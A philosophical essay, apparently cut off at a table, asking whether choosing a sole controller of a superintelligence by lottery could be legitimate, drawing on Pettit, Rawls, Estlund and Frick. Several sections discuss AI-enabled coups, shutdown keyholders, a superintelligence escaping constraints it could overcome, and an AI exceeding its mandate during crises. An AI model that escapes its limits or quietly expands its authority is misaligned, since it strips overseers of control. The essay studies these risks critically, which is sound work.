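Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in Romania in December 1989, when the army stopped defending him and joined the crowds. Charles I governed England without Parliament for eleven years, but he had to summon it in 1640 because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots. Francisco Franco ruled Spain until he died in 1975, and Spaniards voted in free elections less than two years later.

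An invented example shows why this dependence matters. Suppose a ruler needs twenty army units to crush a protest, and each has a 90% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all twenty obey is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. Real units watch one another, so refusals tend to spread or not happen at all. Many rulers have found plenty of soldiers willing to shoot, but before giving the order they have had to consider whether the soldiers would obey.

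Pettit warns against making too much of this. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that people sustain a despot by paying taxes and obeying his laws, so they must be able to bring him down by stopping. Pettit calls this a fallacy because each person obeys expecting everyone else to obey, and they have no plan for stopping together. Romanians did not control Ceaușescu the day before the army changed sides, and a republican would say that he dominated them.

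Ceaușescu's subjects had no plan to remove him, but they might one day have formed one. The lottery winner would dominate their subjects as Ceaușescu did his, and command of a superintelligence could mean that those subjects had no way of ever removing their ruler.

### How an obedient AI could replace them

The winner could replace soldiers with machines that the AI controls. Katzke and Futerman think control of a superintelligence would make a successful coup far more likely, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services held it. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* predicts a global dictatorship in practice, even if a democracy builds the system first.

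Officials restrain rulers less dramatically, by leaking plans, losing files or warning the people on a list. *AGI, governments, and free societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines what happens when AI takes over decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. It warns that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, could produce either a "despotic Leviathan", a state with far greater powers of surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses its legitimacy to private groups with AGI. The draw could produce something of both, since the winner might be a private person with more power than any government.

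*Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* argues, more hopefully, that even a greedy AI that does not share human goals might not take everything. It argues that competition would restrain rival AIs if people could flee from one to another, and that a single AI would act like a rational autocrat, leaving people enough to keep producing because it benefits from what they produce. If Ana won, she would have a similar reason to keep Ben healthy and productive, but only until the AI could run every farm and factory without him.

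Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could keep Ana alive indefinitely, but she could name an heir or order the AI to enforce her laws after her death. Franco's chosen heir, King Juan Carlos, helped dismantle the dictatorship. An AI that reliably followed Ana's last orders would not dismantle hers. On Pettit's account, Ana would presumably stop dominating anyone when she died, because the dead can't interfere at will, but people would still have to live under her laws.

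All of this is forecast, since nobody has built a superintelligence and no ruler has replaced an army with one. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with ECPS, a research centre on populism, the analyst Tom Davidson warns that AI systems may soon improve themselves so quickly that decades of technological progress take only years. He thinks this could concentrate political, corporate and military power to an unprecedented degree.

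The power that AI already gives people over others is much weaker, and falls far short of commanding an army. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms give companies influence over people who can't hold them to account. In one of his examples, a man shopping online for an engagement ring has to hide his searches so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise.

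In 2017, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who had founded OpenAI with Elon Musk and others, sent Musk a memo opposing a structure that would let him "become a dictator if you chose to" (Reason, 2026). The words "if you chose to" express a republican objection, since they concern what Musk would be able to do, whatever he intended. The memo is not, however, evidence of what AI can do.

Even if the forecasts are right, the winner would probably not become independent all at once. On the first day, the AI would run on electricity that other people generated, in buildings that other people guarded and repaired, and those people could refuse to cooperate. They might be needed for weeks or for decades, depending on how quickly the AI could build machines to replace them. Ana would also have a reason not to hurry to dismiss them, since they might be able to tell her whether the AI was really obeying.

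### Three powers of a dominating state

Pettit distinguishes three powers by which a state can dominate its citizens, and he explains how citizens acting together could remove each of them.

*Corralling power* is the power to force people to live in a territory or to stop them from leaving. Pettit does not count everyone's having to live under some state as corralling, because he thinks this results from history and not from any one state's power. Citizens can remove corralling power by upholding a constitutional right to leave.

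If Ana's AI can reach everywhere, Ben cannot escape her power by leaving his country. Ana could order the AI to leave one island alone, so this lack of an exit is not a historical necessity, even if somebody had to control the AI. If she refuses to give the order, she is choosing to keep people under her power. If she gives it, she can cancel it later, so the islanders are outside her power only for as long as she likes.

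*Discriminatory power* is the power to treat individuals differently even when their cases are alike. The usual remedy is the rule of law, under which laws are general, public and fairly stable, and officials apply them equally. Pettit thinks this may work only under a *mixed constitution*, which divides the state into centres of power that check one another and at least makes the courts independent. The Substack essay *The Enlightened Absolutists* traces the idea to Polybius, a Greek writer of the second century BC who thought the Roman republic was stable largely because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could each block the others.

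Ana could appoint judges and tell the AI to obey them, but she could dismiss them if she disliked a ruling. She would also have more power to discriminate than any earlier despot. Past rulers relied on general rules partly because they had too few officials to deal with everyone separately, whereas a superintelligence could write a different law for each of eight billion people and revise it daily.

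*Discretionary power* is the power to choose the laws that apply to everyone. The remedy for it is popular control, which Pettit judges by a *tough-luck test*. If the state builds a prison next to Ben's house, Ben should have good reason to think that a properly working system would have put it there even if nobody in office disliked him.

A supporter of the draw could answer that Ben's whole situation is bad luck, because he lost a fair lottery. But the test applies to each decision, and losing the lottery doesn't explain why the prison is next to his house. Ana wanted it there. If she chose prison sites by lot, the location would also be bad luck, but she would still decide whether to hold that lottery and whether to accept its result.

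### Binding the winner with a promise

Every entrant could promise before the draw to respect everyone's basic liberties. Some winners would mean it and keep their word.

The Romans came close to relying on such a promise. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes how the Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, with full authority for up to six months, and only to preserve the constitution. Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and immediately resigned.

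In Rost's view, this worked because the dictator was not much stronger than everyone else, belonged to a community that expected him to step down, and would have suffered for refusing. When any of these conditions weakens, emergency powers tend to last longer and spread. Ana might still care what her friends expected of her, but she would be far stronger than everyone else, and nobody could punish her for breaking her word.

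According to *The Enlightened Absolutists*, constitutions work by ensuring that people who abuse power face consequences. A promise that nobody can enforce doesn't do this. Katzke and Futerman add that people would depend on the controllers' competence as well as their goodwill. A winner who kept every promise could still give a disastrous order by mistake.

### Rules fixed in the AI

The designers could instead build the AI to refuse certain orders, whoever wins. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, just as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

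Writing these rules before the draw would give even entirely selfish entrants a strong reason to want them strict, because each entrant is almost certain to live under the rules and has almost no chance of being the person they restrain. Once chosen, the winner would have a reason to prefer looser rules.

The rules would still need interpreting. Pettit notes that constitutions and statutes define the basic liberties only in fairly abstract terms, so courts have to keep interpreting them. Suppose Ana orders the AI to delete a pamphlet that criticises her and also explains how to make a poison. If she decides whether freedom of speech covers the pamphlet, she can avoid the rules by interpreting them in her favour. For the rules to bind her, the AI would have to decide for itself or accept a ruling from somebody else.

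Nobody knows how to build such an AI either. Rost asks why a superintelligence would accept limits it could overcome. It might value the limits, but then its designers must already have solved the problem of giving an AI the right values. Its design might make the limits impossible to escape, but nobody has demonstrated this for a system that capable. Or it might not be clever enough to escape them, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent. Rost leaves open one other possibility, that the AI would conclude for itself that keeping people's trust was worth the restriction.

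The same puzzle applies to an AI that protected Ben from Ana. It would have to refuse any orders from her that the rules forbid, and keep following the rules itself even when it found a way around them.

### People who can enforce the limits

The remaining option is to give other people the means to stop the winner. For example, a hundred people in different countries could each hold part of a key, and any sixty of them could combine their parts to shut down the AI.

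Ana must not be able to take the keys away, and the keys must work against a superintelligence that has had time to prepare. Rost argues that a formal right to overrule a superintelligence is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it. Legislators can control a central bank because they can tell whether it has met its inflation target and can change its mandate. The keyholders, however, would have to judge whether the AI was doing something forbidden, and much of their information might come from the AI.

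For this reason, Rost expects checks that are independent in ordinary institutions to fail together. Suppose a court, a parliament and the press each have a 20% chance of missing an abuse. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2<sup>3</sup>, or 0.8%. If all three rely on the same faulty understanding of what the AI is doing, the chance is 20%, and adding a fourth body with the same understanding won't reduce it.

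The keyholders might also become new masters, which is Simpson's objection to popular control in general. Pettit answers that a corporate body, such as a state, can make new plans as circumstances change, while a *team* can only carry out plans it already has. For example, following the rules of the road lets drivers work together to avoid collisions, but not to attack cyclists, because they have no plan for doing so. In Pettit's view, citizens who vote, protest and go to court are a team in this sense.

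His answer is more convincing for billions of voters than for a hundred keyholders. The keyholders could meet, agree on a plan, and threaten to turn off the AI that runs the hospitals unless everyone obeyed them. To be a team in Pettit's sense, they would probably have to be far more numerous, and their keys would have to permit only one or two actions that everyone had agreed on in advance.

### The dilemma

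All three ways of binding the winner lead to the same dilemma. Suppose one limit is that the AI must never silence anyone, and Ana, the winner, comes to want to silence Ben. If she can override this limit, Ben was only ever speaking with her permission, so she dominates him. If she can't, something can overrule her on this question, so she is not a sole controller.

This is partly a matter of definition, and a supporter of the draw might happily give up the title and propose choosing a *limited* controller by lot instead. But that would weaken their original argument that a lottery is the fairest way to allot a power nobody can divide. If the designers can keep control over speech from the winner, they can divide command by subject, and could let voters decide about taxes and an elected council decide about health.

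To justify giving the rest to one person, the supporter would have to show that some questions need a single decision-maker. That may be true of how to respond to an attack that leaves no time for a committee to meet. But it would justify only a much smaller office, and perhaps one that a new person could hold each year.

Limits can also vary in strength. No constitution can withstand every attempt to break it, and Pettit's eyeball test does not require perfect protection. Ben might be protected enough if Ana could silence him only by persuading thousands of engineers to spend several years rebuilding the AI. But she would then depend on other people's cooperation, as Ceaușescu and Charles I did.

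### How narrow the limits could be

Supporters of a limited controller will want to restrict the winner as little as possible. Suppose the AI refuses only direct orders to silence people, lock them up or keep them apart. Ana, the winner, can't have Ben arrested for his pamphlet, but she can still stop his income, cut off his electricity, or have the AI persuade his readers that he is a liar.

Penalties and deception are interference too, so the limits would have to cover them. If Ana controlled most of the economy, she could punish people by taking away almost anything they needed. Everyone would therefore need a secure minimum of food, housing, energy and communications that she couldn't take away.

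She might also try to get round the rules by having engineers build a second superintelligence that isn't bound by them. The first AI would have to stop her and anyone else who tried. It would also have to protect Ben from his neighbours, since republicans want the law to defend people's basic liberties as well as leave people alone.

The limits could still leave some large decisions to Ana. She could direct scientific research, choose which bridges to build, and decide what to do with any wealth left over once everyone had the secure minimum. These powers need not give Ben reason to fear her, though he could still object that he has no say in how she uses them. But the limits would have to be more than a short list of forbidden orders.

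Keeping the office this small might be difficult. Rost describes how a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government could gradually acquire more power. Legislatures might see how well it performed and hand over further tasks. In a pandemic or a war, it might exceed its mandate, and people might approve afterwards because its actions had worked. Subjects also overlap, so responsibility for defence could turn into control over what people say about defence. Ana's office could grow in all these ways, often with the agreement of the people who were losing control.

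### The AI as a master

If the AI enforces the limits on Ana, nobody may be able to overrule the AI. Robert Sparrow argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) that even a benevolent superintelligence would dominate people, because it could interfere in their choices without regard to their interests. He compares them to the pets of kind owners. Luck replies in *Freedom, AI and God* (2025) that domination by a friendly superintelligence might not be so bad. Someone could agree with Luck and still accept that people would lose their freedom, if they thought the benefits could be worth the loss.

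Others doubt that an algorithm can dominate anyone. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, whose argument Hamilton discusses, say government by algorithm could reduce domination because algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and aren't influenced by hunger, pride or a bad mood. But they accept that an algorithm can transmit the will of the people who made it. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, they think citizens need equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge the bank's decisions.

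This argument works better for a loan program than for a superintelligence. An AI that interprets vague rules, anticipates how Ana might evade them and decides how to stop her exercises something very like discretion. Ben would have to live with its decisions whether or not it has a will.

An AI that only refuses forbidden orders has little power over Ben, but it wouldn't prevent Ana from building another one. An AI that searches for secret laboratories, guarantees everyone's food and settles disputes about the rules is more like a government. Ben becomes more dependent on it as it gets better at protecting him from Ana.

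Kolodny could still count this as progress, since he thinks only a human being can be Ben's superior. Republicans would want the people living under the AI to be able to challenge its rulings and change its rules. If they could, the public would control the AI, and the winner of the draw would no longer have a clear role.

### Whether the gap in ability is the real problem

Rost thinks institutions may be unable to solve this problem. He considers a superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. A constitution confines it to a few subjects, human institutions can suspend or replace it, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job.

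Rost assesses this arrangement on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, non-domination, resilience, whether people can correct the AI or shut it down, and whether it handles only what lower levels of government can't. He finds structural failures on four of them. Better institutions might keep the AI within its role and make the system more resilient, but Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and non-domination call for new political theory.

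Republicans normally reform a dominating institution by narrowing its mandate, supervising it more closely or replacing the people in charge. Rost argues that these reforms work only if the supervisors can understand and challenge what the institution does. When the institution is vastly more capable than they are, that gap is itself the source of domination, and reformers have no particular defect to fix.

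He is writing about an AI that governs, but the argument also applies to a person who commands an AI. An obedient superintelligence would give Ana the same advantage over anyone who wanted to challenge her orders. It might also put her at a disadvantage, because if she can't follow the AI's reasoning, she may just be choosing between options it has prepared for her.

However, domination requires the power to interfere with people at will, and being more capable than they are doesn't by itself provide that power. A brilliant prisoner may be much cleverer than the guards and still have to stay in the cell. Rost's argument therefore needs the further claim that a superintelligence could turn its abilities into power whatever its supervisors did. That is easy to believe of an AI that runs the army and the factories, as the winner's would, but less obvious for one that only answers questions in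 a sealed building.

Rost also considers the objection that his standards guarantee his result, because they come from theories that assume people can understand those who govern them. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability. This shows that an institution can do well by his standards, but not that anything far more capable than its supervisors could do so.

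Rost's conclusion about legitimacy depends on whether people can't see the AI's reasoning or can see it but can't follow it. Better tools for inspecting AI systems might solve the first problem, and Rost accepts that his assessment would change substantially if that were the only problem. He also suggests that strong structural constraints might one day protect people from domination even if they couldn't contest the AI's decisions, although nobody has yet worked out how.

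### What republican writers propose

Most proposals in this literature try to prevent anyone from gaining such power. Hamilton wants people to have what Pettit calls "antipower", here meaning ways to hold algorithms and the companies behind them to account. He thinks national laws are not enough, because the companies work across borders and innovate faster than states can regulate them. Jamie Susskind, in *The Digital Republic*, would require algorithms to meet moral standards that each community sets democratically. Hamilton objects that such standards could still leave some of the community's members dominated.

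Another possibility is to divide control, and the mixed constitution is an obvious model for this. Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would need several AI systems that check one another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues for a pluralist approach to AI on strategic grounds. It claims that the United States can beat China at building the most advanced systems but not at centralising power, which an authoritarian state does more easily. The article accepts that some things should stay restricted, such as AI capabilities that could help a stranger make a pathogen. Pluralism helps only if several systems can check one another, which is impossible if control is indivisible, as the thought experiment assumes.

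Sparrow goes further and argues that concern for human freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence could preserve liberal democracy only if it were accountable to democratic institutions, and they doubt it can be. If nothing can effectively limit its power, they say, the best outcome may be "enlightened despotism".

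## Whether a fair procedure can make lasting subjection legitimate

Even if an enlightened despot were the best that people could hope for, it would matter how that despot came to power. A defender of the draw can say that a fair lottery gives the winner a right to rule that someone who stole power would lack.

This claim combines three questions that Kolodny separates in *Rule Over None I* (2014), where he asks what justifies democracy. Suppose Ana wins the draw and orders Ben to leave his home town. The questions are why people should have chosen their controller by lot, why Ben should obey the order, and why Ana may have machines remove him if he refuses. A good answer to one may not answer the others. Flatmates can have good reasons to draw lots for the washing-up, and the loser may have a duty to do it, but the others have no right to lock him in the kitchen until he has finished.

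Equal chances and the exclusion of bad reasons mainly support using a lottery. To show that Ana's rule is legitimate, the defender must also show that she may enforce her orders.

### Fair bets

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls gives the best-known account of how a procedure can make its own result fair. He calls this *pure procedural justice*. In other cases, there is a standard for the right result before the procedure begins. People dividing a cake know that equal slices are fair, and they can get them by making the person who cuts take the last slice. A criminal court should convict only the guilty, though no trial can guarantee this.

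Gambling has no such independent standard. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each start with £100, make a series of fair bets, and finish with £250, £40 and £10. No other division would have been the right one, and this one is fair because fair bets produced it. The defender can likewise argue that if nobody has a better claim to command of the AI than anybody else, whoever wins it in a fair lottery holds it fairly.

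Rawls assumes that the players join freely, nobody cheats, and each bet has an expected gain of zero. The players must also actually play, so the head of the laboratory can't justify keeping the AI by pointing out that he might have won it in a fair lottery. Rawls's account therefore lets the lottery's defender distinguish the winner from a usurper.

But the players stake only money, and their rights stay the same. After Ben loses £60, Ana still can't enter his house without permission, and he can stop playing and go home. Rawls thinks pure procedural justice works only against a background of just institutions, which for him must secure equal basic liberties, and in the draw people would be staking those liberties.

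Rawls also compares choosing a constitution to a criminal trial, because people can judge a constitution by whether it tends to produce just laws. So on his theory, a fair lottery could not settle whether Ana's rule was just.

### An equal chance of being anyone

The defender could instead draw on Harsanyi, who proposed in a 1953 paper on welfare economics and risk that people judge a society impartially if they choose it as though they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. A rational chooser in this position would pick the society with the highest average well-being.

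Suppose there are *N* people, and each has a well-being of *S* without a sole controller. With one, the winner has *W* and everyone else has *L*. Harsanyi's chooser prefers the society with the controller if

(1/*N*) × *W* + (1 − 1/*N*) × *L* > *S*,

which is the same as

*W* − *S* > (*N* − 1) × (*S* − *L*).

With eight billion people, if each loser is even one unit worse off, the winner has to gain about eight billion units to make up for it. It is hard to believe that anyone's life could go that well, so in practice the chooser can ignore the winner's gain and ask whether the losers would be better off.

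The answer depends on how the winner is likely to behave. Suppose people's well-being is 50 without a controller, 80 under a benign one and 0 under a malign one. The chooser then accepts a controller who is more than 62.5% likely to be benign. If a malign controller could reduce people's well-being to −1,000, that threshold rises to 97.2%. If people would mind their subjection enough to lose 30 units even under a benign controller, no probability is high enough.

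Rawls objected that people who didn't know what place they would have in society would not gamble with their basic liberties. Harsanyi replied that always avoiding the worst possible outcome leads to absurd choices, such as someone in New York turning down a wonderful job in Chicago because the plane might crash. A defender of the lottery could give the same reply about the danger of a cruel winner, if that danger is small. The reply doesn't work for subjection, because almost every entrant will lose and be subject to the winner.

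A more basic difficulty is that the equal chance in Harsanyi's argument differs from the one in the draw. His chooser imagines having an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or anyone else. The chooser can imagine this even if Ana inherits command or steals it, and average well-being is the same if she then behaves in the same way. The argument could support a sole controller who made people happy, but it supports choosing one by lot only if lotteries pick better rulers.

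### If fairness were enough, a coin would do

Estlund points out that if only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well as a vote, and this applies to the draw too. Hardly anyone thinks a coin toss would do, so democracy must have some other advantage. In *Debate* (2009), Estlund argues that part of this advantage is that democratic procedures tend to make better decisions.

Estlund describes fair procedures as a fallback. If people agree on the best policy, they can adopt it. If they don't, they might agree on who would choose well, or at least agree to satisfy as many people's preferences as possible. They have to resort to chance, which favours nobody's opinion, only if they disagree about all of this. He concludes that procedural fairness has a "thin and only occasional value". A parent who buys a cinema ticket for their own child and not for the neighbour's hasn't used a fair procedure,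 but hasn't treated anyone unfairly.

The defender could say that humanity would have to choose by lot because people disagree about what a superintelligence should do and about whom they could trust with it.

When people disagree about an outcome and fall back on a fair procedure, the procedure shouldn't override what they agree on. Estlund says that if two friends both prefer one evening's entertainment to another, a fair method shouldn't give them the one they both like less. If nearly everyone would rather have no sole controller than a random one, people already have a reason to reject every result the draw could produce.

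It also matters who writes the list of options. Thomas Christiano, whose book Estlund is discussing, had pointed out that somebody has to decide which alternatives a random choice is made from. Estlund replies that people could compile the list arbitrarily, perhaps from proposals in the newspapers, and that anyone who skewed it to suit their own preferences should be fired. The list for the AI draw contains about eight billion names but not "nobody" or "a council of fifty", and the decision to leave those options out was far more important than which name is drawn.

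Estlund considers a coin toss an absurd way to make political decisions, even when the toss would only settle a policy. Drawing lots for a sole AI controller is harder to justify because it puts someone in charge.

### The slavery lottery

Suppose a hundred people on an island hold a lottery, and the winner owns the other ninety-nine for life. Each person has a 1% chance of winning, and nobody cheats.

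Even if the island lottery was perfectly fair, most people would think that the losers, who are still slaves, have a right to run away and that the owner has no right to send anyone after them. If they're right, a fair lottery isn't enough to make lasting subjection legitimate, and a defender of choosing the AI controller by lot has to find a relevant difference between that lottery and the one on the island.

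Cruelty can't be the difference, because the island's owner might be as kind as Nora's husband, and the others would still be slaves.

A more promising difference is that slave owners live off their slaves' work and can sell them. Ana, with a superintelligence, might need nobody's work, so the losers of the draw would probably have easier lives than most slaves have had. But she could still put them to work or give a friend command over them. In other ways the losers would be in a weaker position than the ninety-nine islanders, who could overpower their owner while he slept or might be rescued by a passing ship.

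The defender's best answer is that somebody may have to control the AI, whereas nobody needs to own the islanders. Necessity does seem to matter. Rawls imagines city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree to enslave them instead. Every citizen runs some risk of capture. Rawls thinks this slavery could be less unjust than the killing it replaces, as long as the slaves' children are free and their masters don't treat them too harshly. But he regards it only as an improvement and expects people to abandon it in time. Necessity could likewise give people a reason to tolerate Ana's rule, but it wouldn't make her rule just, and that reason would have little to do with everyone having had an equal chance to rule.

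The comparison with slavery might also apply to democracy. Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, tells a story in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) about a slave whose cruel master gradually becomes kinder and gives him more time to himself. The master then lets his ten thousand other slaves decide by vote what everyone must do, and eventually they let the slave vote too. Nozick asks at what point the slave stopped being a slave. If he never did, then citizens of a democracy are also slaves, and the losers of the draw have no special complaint.

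Estlund's *Epistocratic Paternalism* (2019) offers an answer. It rejects the view that a right against slavery is a right to be subject only to one's own will. That would also be a right against democracy, since voters are mostly subject to other voters. Estlund suggests that people may instead have a right against *asymmetrical* subjection. In a democracy, roughly, nobody has a legal power over others that those others don't also have over them. Nozick's slave reaches this position only when his vote counts equally with everybody else's, and the islanders and the losers of the draw never reach it.

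Estlund doesn't assume that such a right is absolute. Adults may overrule a young child who is about to make a serious mistake, and he asks whether a large enough gap in competence could also justify giving wiser citizens more political power. A defender might say that Ana, advised by a superintelligence, would govern so much better than voters that they would be like children by comparison.

Nobody may run a competent adult's life just because they could run it better. Estlund thinks the person must also fall below some threshold of competence before anyone else may take over. The lottery didn't pick Ana, the winner, for her wisdom, and the gap in competence is between the AI and everyone else, including her. That gap might be a reason for people to take the AI's advice, but it isn't a reason for them to obey Ana, who can ignore that advice whenever she likes.

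### Giving up freedom for good

If everybody entered the lottery voluntarily, its defender could also appeal to their actual consent. But two classic arguments suggest that even willing people can't give up their freedom permanently.

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who had argued that if one person can sell himself into slavery, a whole people can make itself subject to a king. Rousseau asked what the people would get in return. He allowed that a king might keep the peace, but replied that prisoners live peacefully in dungeons too. With a superintelligence, Ana could give people far more than peace, which weakens this part of the argument.

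Rousseau's other argument applies however generous the ruler is. Under an agreement that gives one side absolute authority and demands unlimited obedience from the other, the ruler owes her subjects nothing. If Ben has handed over all his rights, he has none left to hold Ana to her side of the bargain. Rousseau thought such an agreement was empty and created no duty to obey.

Rousseau's own social contract also requires people to give up all their rights, but to the whole community and on the same terms. Each person gains the same rights over the others that they gain over him. In the draw, everyone offers to give up the same rights, but only the losers have to give them up, and they gain nothing from the winner in return.

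In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. He thought the law should usually respect people's voluntary choices out of regard for their liberty. But such a person gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act, so enforcing the sale would defeat the purpose of respecting his choice. Mill knew that people constantly limit their freedom through jobs and contracts, and he didn't object to all such commitments.

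Entering the draw is much like selling oneself into slavery, because each entrant is almost certain to lose their freedom. The tiny chance of winning makes it only slightly less like a sale. If only one islander in a million became a slave, it would be less clear what Mill's argument implied, since people risk losing all their future choices whenever they cross a busy road.

Nozick disagreed with Mill and thought a free society would let adults sell themselves into slavery. Those who share his view can reject Mill's objection, but they would still have to show that people had a real choice about entering the lottery. If the winner will rule everyone, a person who refuses a ticket gives up the chance to win and is still subject to the winner's power.

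### Measuring complaints before and after the result

In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, people should act on principles that no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon compares individuals' complaints one at a time, so small benefits to many people don't simply add up to outweigh a terrible loss to one. Contractualists disagree about how to measure the complaint of someone exposed to a risk.

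In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends measuring complaints ex ante. In one example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a limp for life. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand would probably die. Frick favours the second vaccine because it gives every child the better prospect. Someone who measures complaints ex post compares the children who die with children who limp, and so has reason to choose the first vaccine.

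Ex ante contractualism discounts a complaint by the chance that the harm won't happen, so a child's complaint about a 0.1% risk of death is a thousandth as strong as a complaint about certain death. Ben's risk of losing the draw is 1 − 1/*N*, so his complaint about subjection keeps almost its full strength, even though everybody's prospects are the same. The discount helps the draw's defender answer complaints about *abuse*, if abuse is unlikely. The choice between the two ways of measuring complaints therefore affects how seriously to take the danger of a cruel winner, but hardly affects whether people can object to having a master.

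To see a case where they do disagree, reverse the slavery lottery so that the hundred islanders draw one *slave* to serve the other ninety-nine. Suppose each islander has a well-being of 60 now, and would have 70 as a master and 0 as a slave. Each can expect

0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 0 = 69.3,

which is better than 60. If contractualists looked only at these prospects, they would have to approve.

Frick avoids such results with his *decomposition test*. People who carry out a plan in several steps must be able to justify each step to everyone when they take it. Vaccinating a child is a single act, and afterwards nobody has to do anything to the unlucky children. But every morning the islanders have to force a particular woman to work. She has already lost the lottery, so they can't justify this to her by describing her prospects before it, when her risk of slavery was 1%.

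Frick doesn't discuss lotteries for power, but his test seems to count heavily against the draw. The draw is only one step, and each time Ana gives Ben an order, she must be able to justify it to him then, when everyone knows that he lost. A kind and sensible order might pass, but because of what it requires rather than because Ben once had a chance of winning.

Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend the ex post approach in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (2013). They argue, roughly, that if someone knows they would make a particular choice whatever the missing information turned out to be, they should make that choice now. Suppose Ben would refuse to make Ana, Carla or anyone else in the draw the permanent sole controller. He then knows that he would reject the result whoever won, so he should reject the draw.

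The defender can reasonably reply that someone may reject every named candidate and still accept a draw among them. A doctor with only one kidney to give might refuse to simply hand it to Ana or to Ben, yet be happy to toss a coin, because she objected only to favouritism. This reply succeeds if someone rejects each candidate because choosing that person would be unfair to everyone else. It fails if they reject each candidate because they don't want anyone to have such power, since they will still have that objection after a fair draw.

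### The appointment and the orders

Even if the defender could overcome all these difficulties and show that people had authorised Ana's appointment, it wouldn't follow that they had authorised everything she did next.

A court can choose twelve jurors by lot, and a defendant may have no complaint about who they are, but their fair selection alone does not oblige the defendant to accept the verdict. The jurors must also hear the evidence and follow the judge's directions on the law, and a higher court can overturn a conviction if the trial goes badly wrong.

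Thomas Hobbes tried to close this gap. In *Leviathan* (1651), subjects authorise all their sovereign's future actions, so those actions count as each subject's own. Those who voted against the sovereign are bound too, because they tacitly agreed to accept the assembly's decision when they joined it. A defender of the lottery could say the same of everyone who took a ticket. But Hobbes thought people couldn't give up the right to resist someone who came to kill, wound or imprison them, even if that person was the ruler they had authorised. So authorisation doesn't answer all of Kolodny's questions even in Hobbes's theory.

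Pettit's tough-luck test applies to each order, so bad luck in the draw can't excuse what the winner does later. The test allows for some bad motives. An official who hates Ben may be delighted to put a prison next to his house, but the decision can still pass if the system, working properly, would have put it there anyway. Ben doesn't have to believe this, and he can keep campaigning to have the prison moved. Pettit considers an indifferent will as much of a problem as a hostile one.

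Ana's appointment could pass a similar test, since the machine would still have drawn her number if nobody had any feelings about Ben. But there may be no answer to where she would have put the prison if she had no feelings about him, because the system consists of her deciding. She might follow an engineer's survey, and Ben might then be right to blame the geology, but she would still have chosen to follow the survey.

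### People born after the draw

Everything a defender can say about equal chances applies only to people who had one, which leaves out everyone born after the draw.

They would become the majority within a few decades. In the UN's projections, the median age of the world's population in mid-2026 is 31.1, according to *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, and Our World in Data's *How old are you compared to most people?* gives 42.1 for 2100. If everyone alive in mid-2026 entered a draw held then, the newcomers would outnumber the surviving entrants once more years had passed than the median age. Assuming that the median age rises in a straight line, and that *t* is the number of years since the draw, this happens when

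*t* = 31.1 + (11/74) × *t*,

which gives about 36.5 years, or around 2063.

Birth figures lead to a similar estimate. The world will have 130 to 140 million births a year over the coming decades, according to Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate*, and Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and the UN's 2024 Population Projections* reports that the population should pass 10 billion by 2061. At 135 million births a year, it would take about 37 years for five billion people to be born, and slightly longer for five billion of them to be alive at once. If only people over 18 could enter the draw, those without a ticket would be the majority after about 15 years. All these estimates assume that the winner doesn't change lifespans or birth rates, and a superintelligence could easily change both.

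Thomas Jefferson made a similar calculation in a letter to James Madison in 1789. Using French mortality tables, he worked out that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years. He concluded that no generation could bind the next and that every constitution should expire after that period. Madison thought this would cause chaos, and that people who didn't object to the laws they inherited could count as accepting them.

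Madison's reply works reasonably well for a constitution that people can amend. An American born in 1950 had no say in the original text but could vote for politicians who wanted to change it. A girl born in the tenth year of Ana's rule can't change anything unless Ana agrees, so her silence is poor evidence that she accepts it.

The defender might reply that the girl owes her existence to the draw. A different winner would have changed so many lives that her parents might never have met, so she can't say the draw made her worse off. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Gregory Kavka (1982) imagined a couple who agree, for money, to have a child and hand it to a rich man as a slave. The child would never have existed without the agreement and may even be glad to be alive, but few people would conclude that the child has no complaint. The girl can object to living under Ana's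 power without claiming that she would otherwise have had a better life.

Rousseau also argued that even if a man could give himself away, he couldn't give away his children, because their freedom belongs to them. He thought an absolute government could be legitimate only if each new generation were free to accept or reject it, in which case it would no longer be absolute. The organisers could try to include later generations by holding a new draw every thirty years. But Ana would have to hand over the AI at the end of her term, and if nobody can overrule her, the next draw will happen only with her consent.

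## How the draw compares with other ways of settling control

Anyone who rejects the draw still has to say what should happen to the AI. The table shows who, on the republican view, could interfere with whom at will under the draw and each of six alternatives.

| Way of settling control | Who could interfere with whom at will |
|---|---|
| The draw | The winner, with everyone else |
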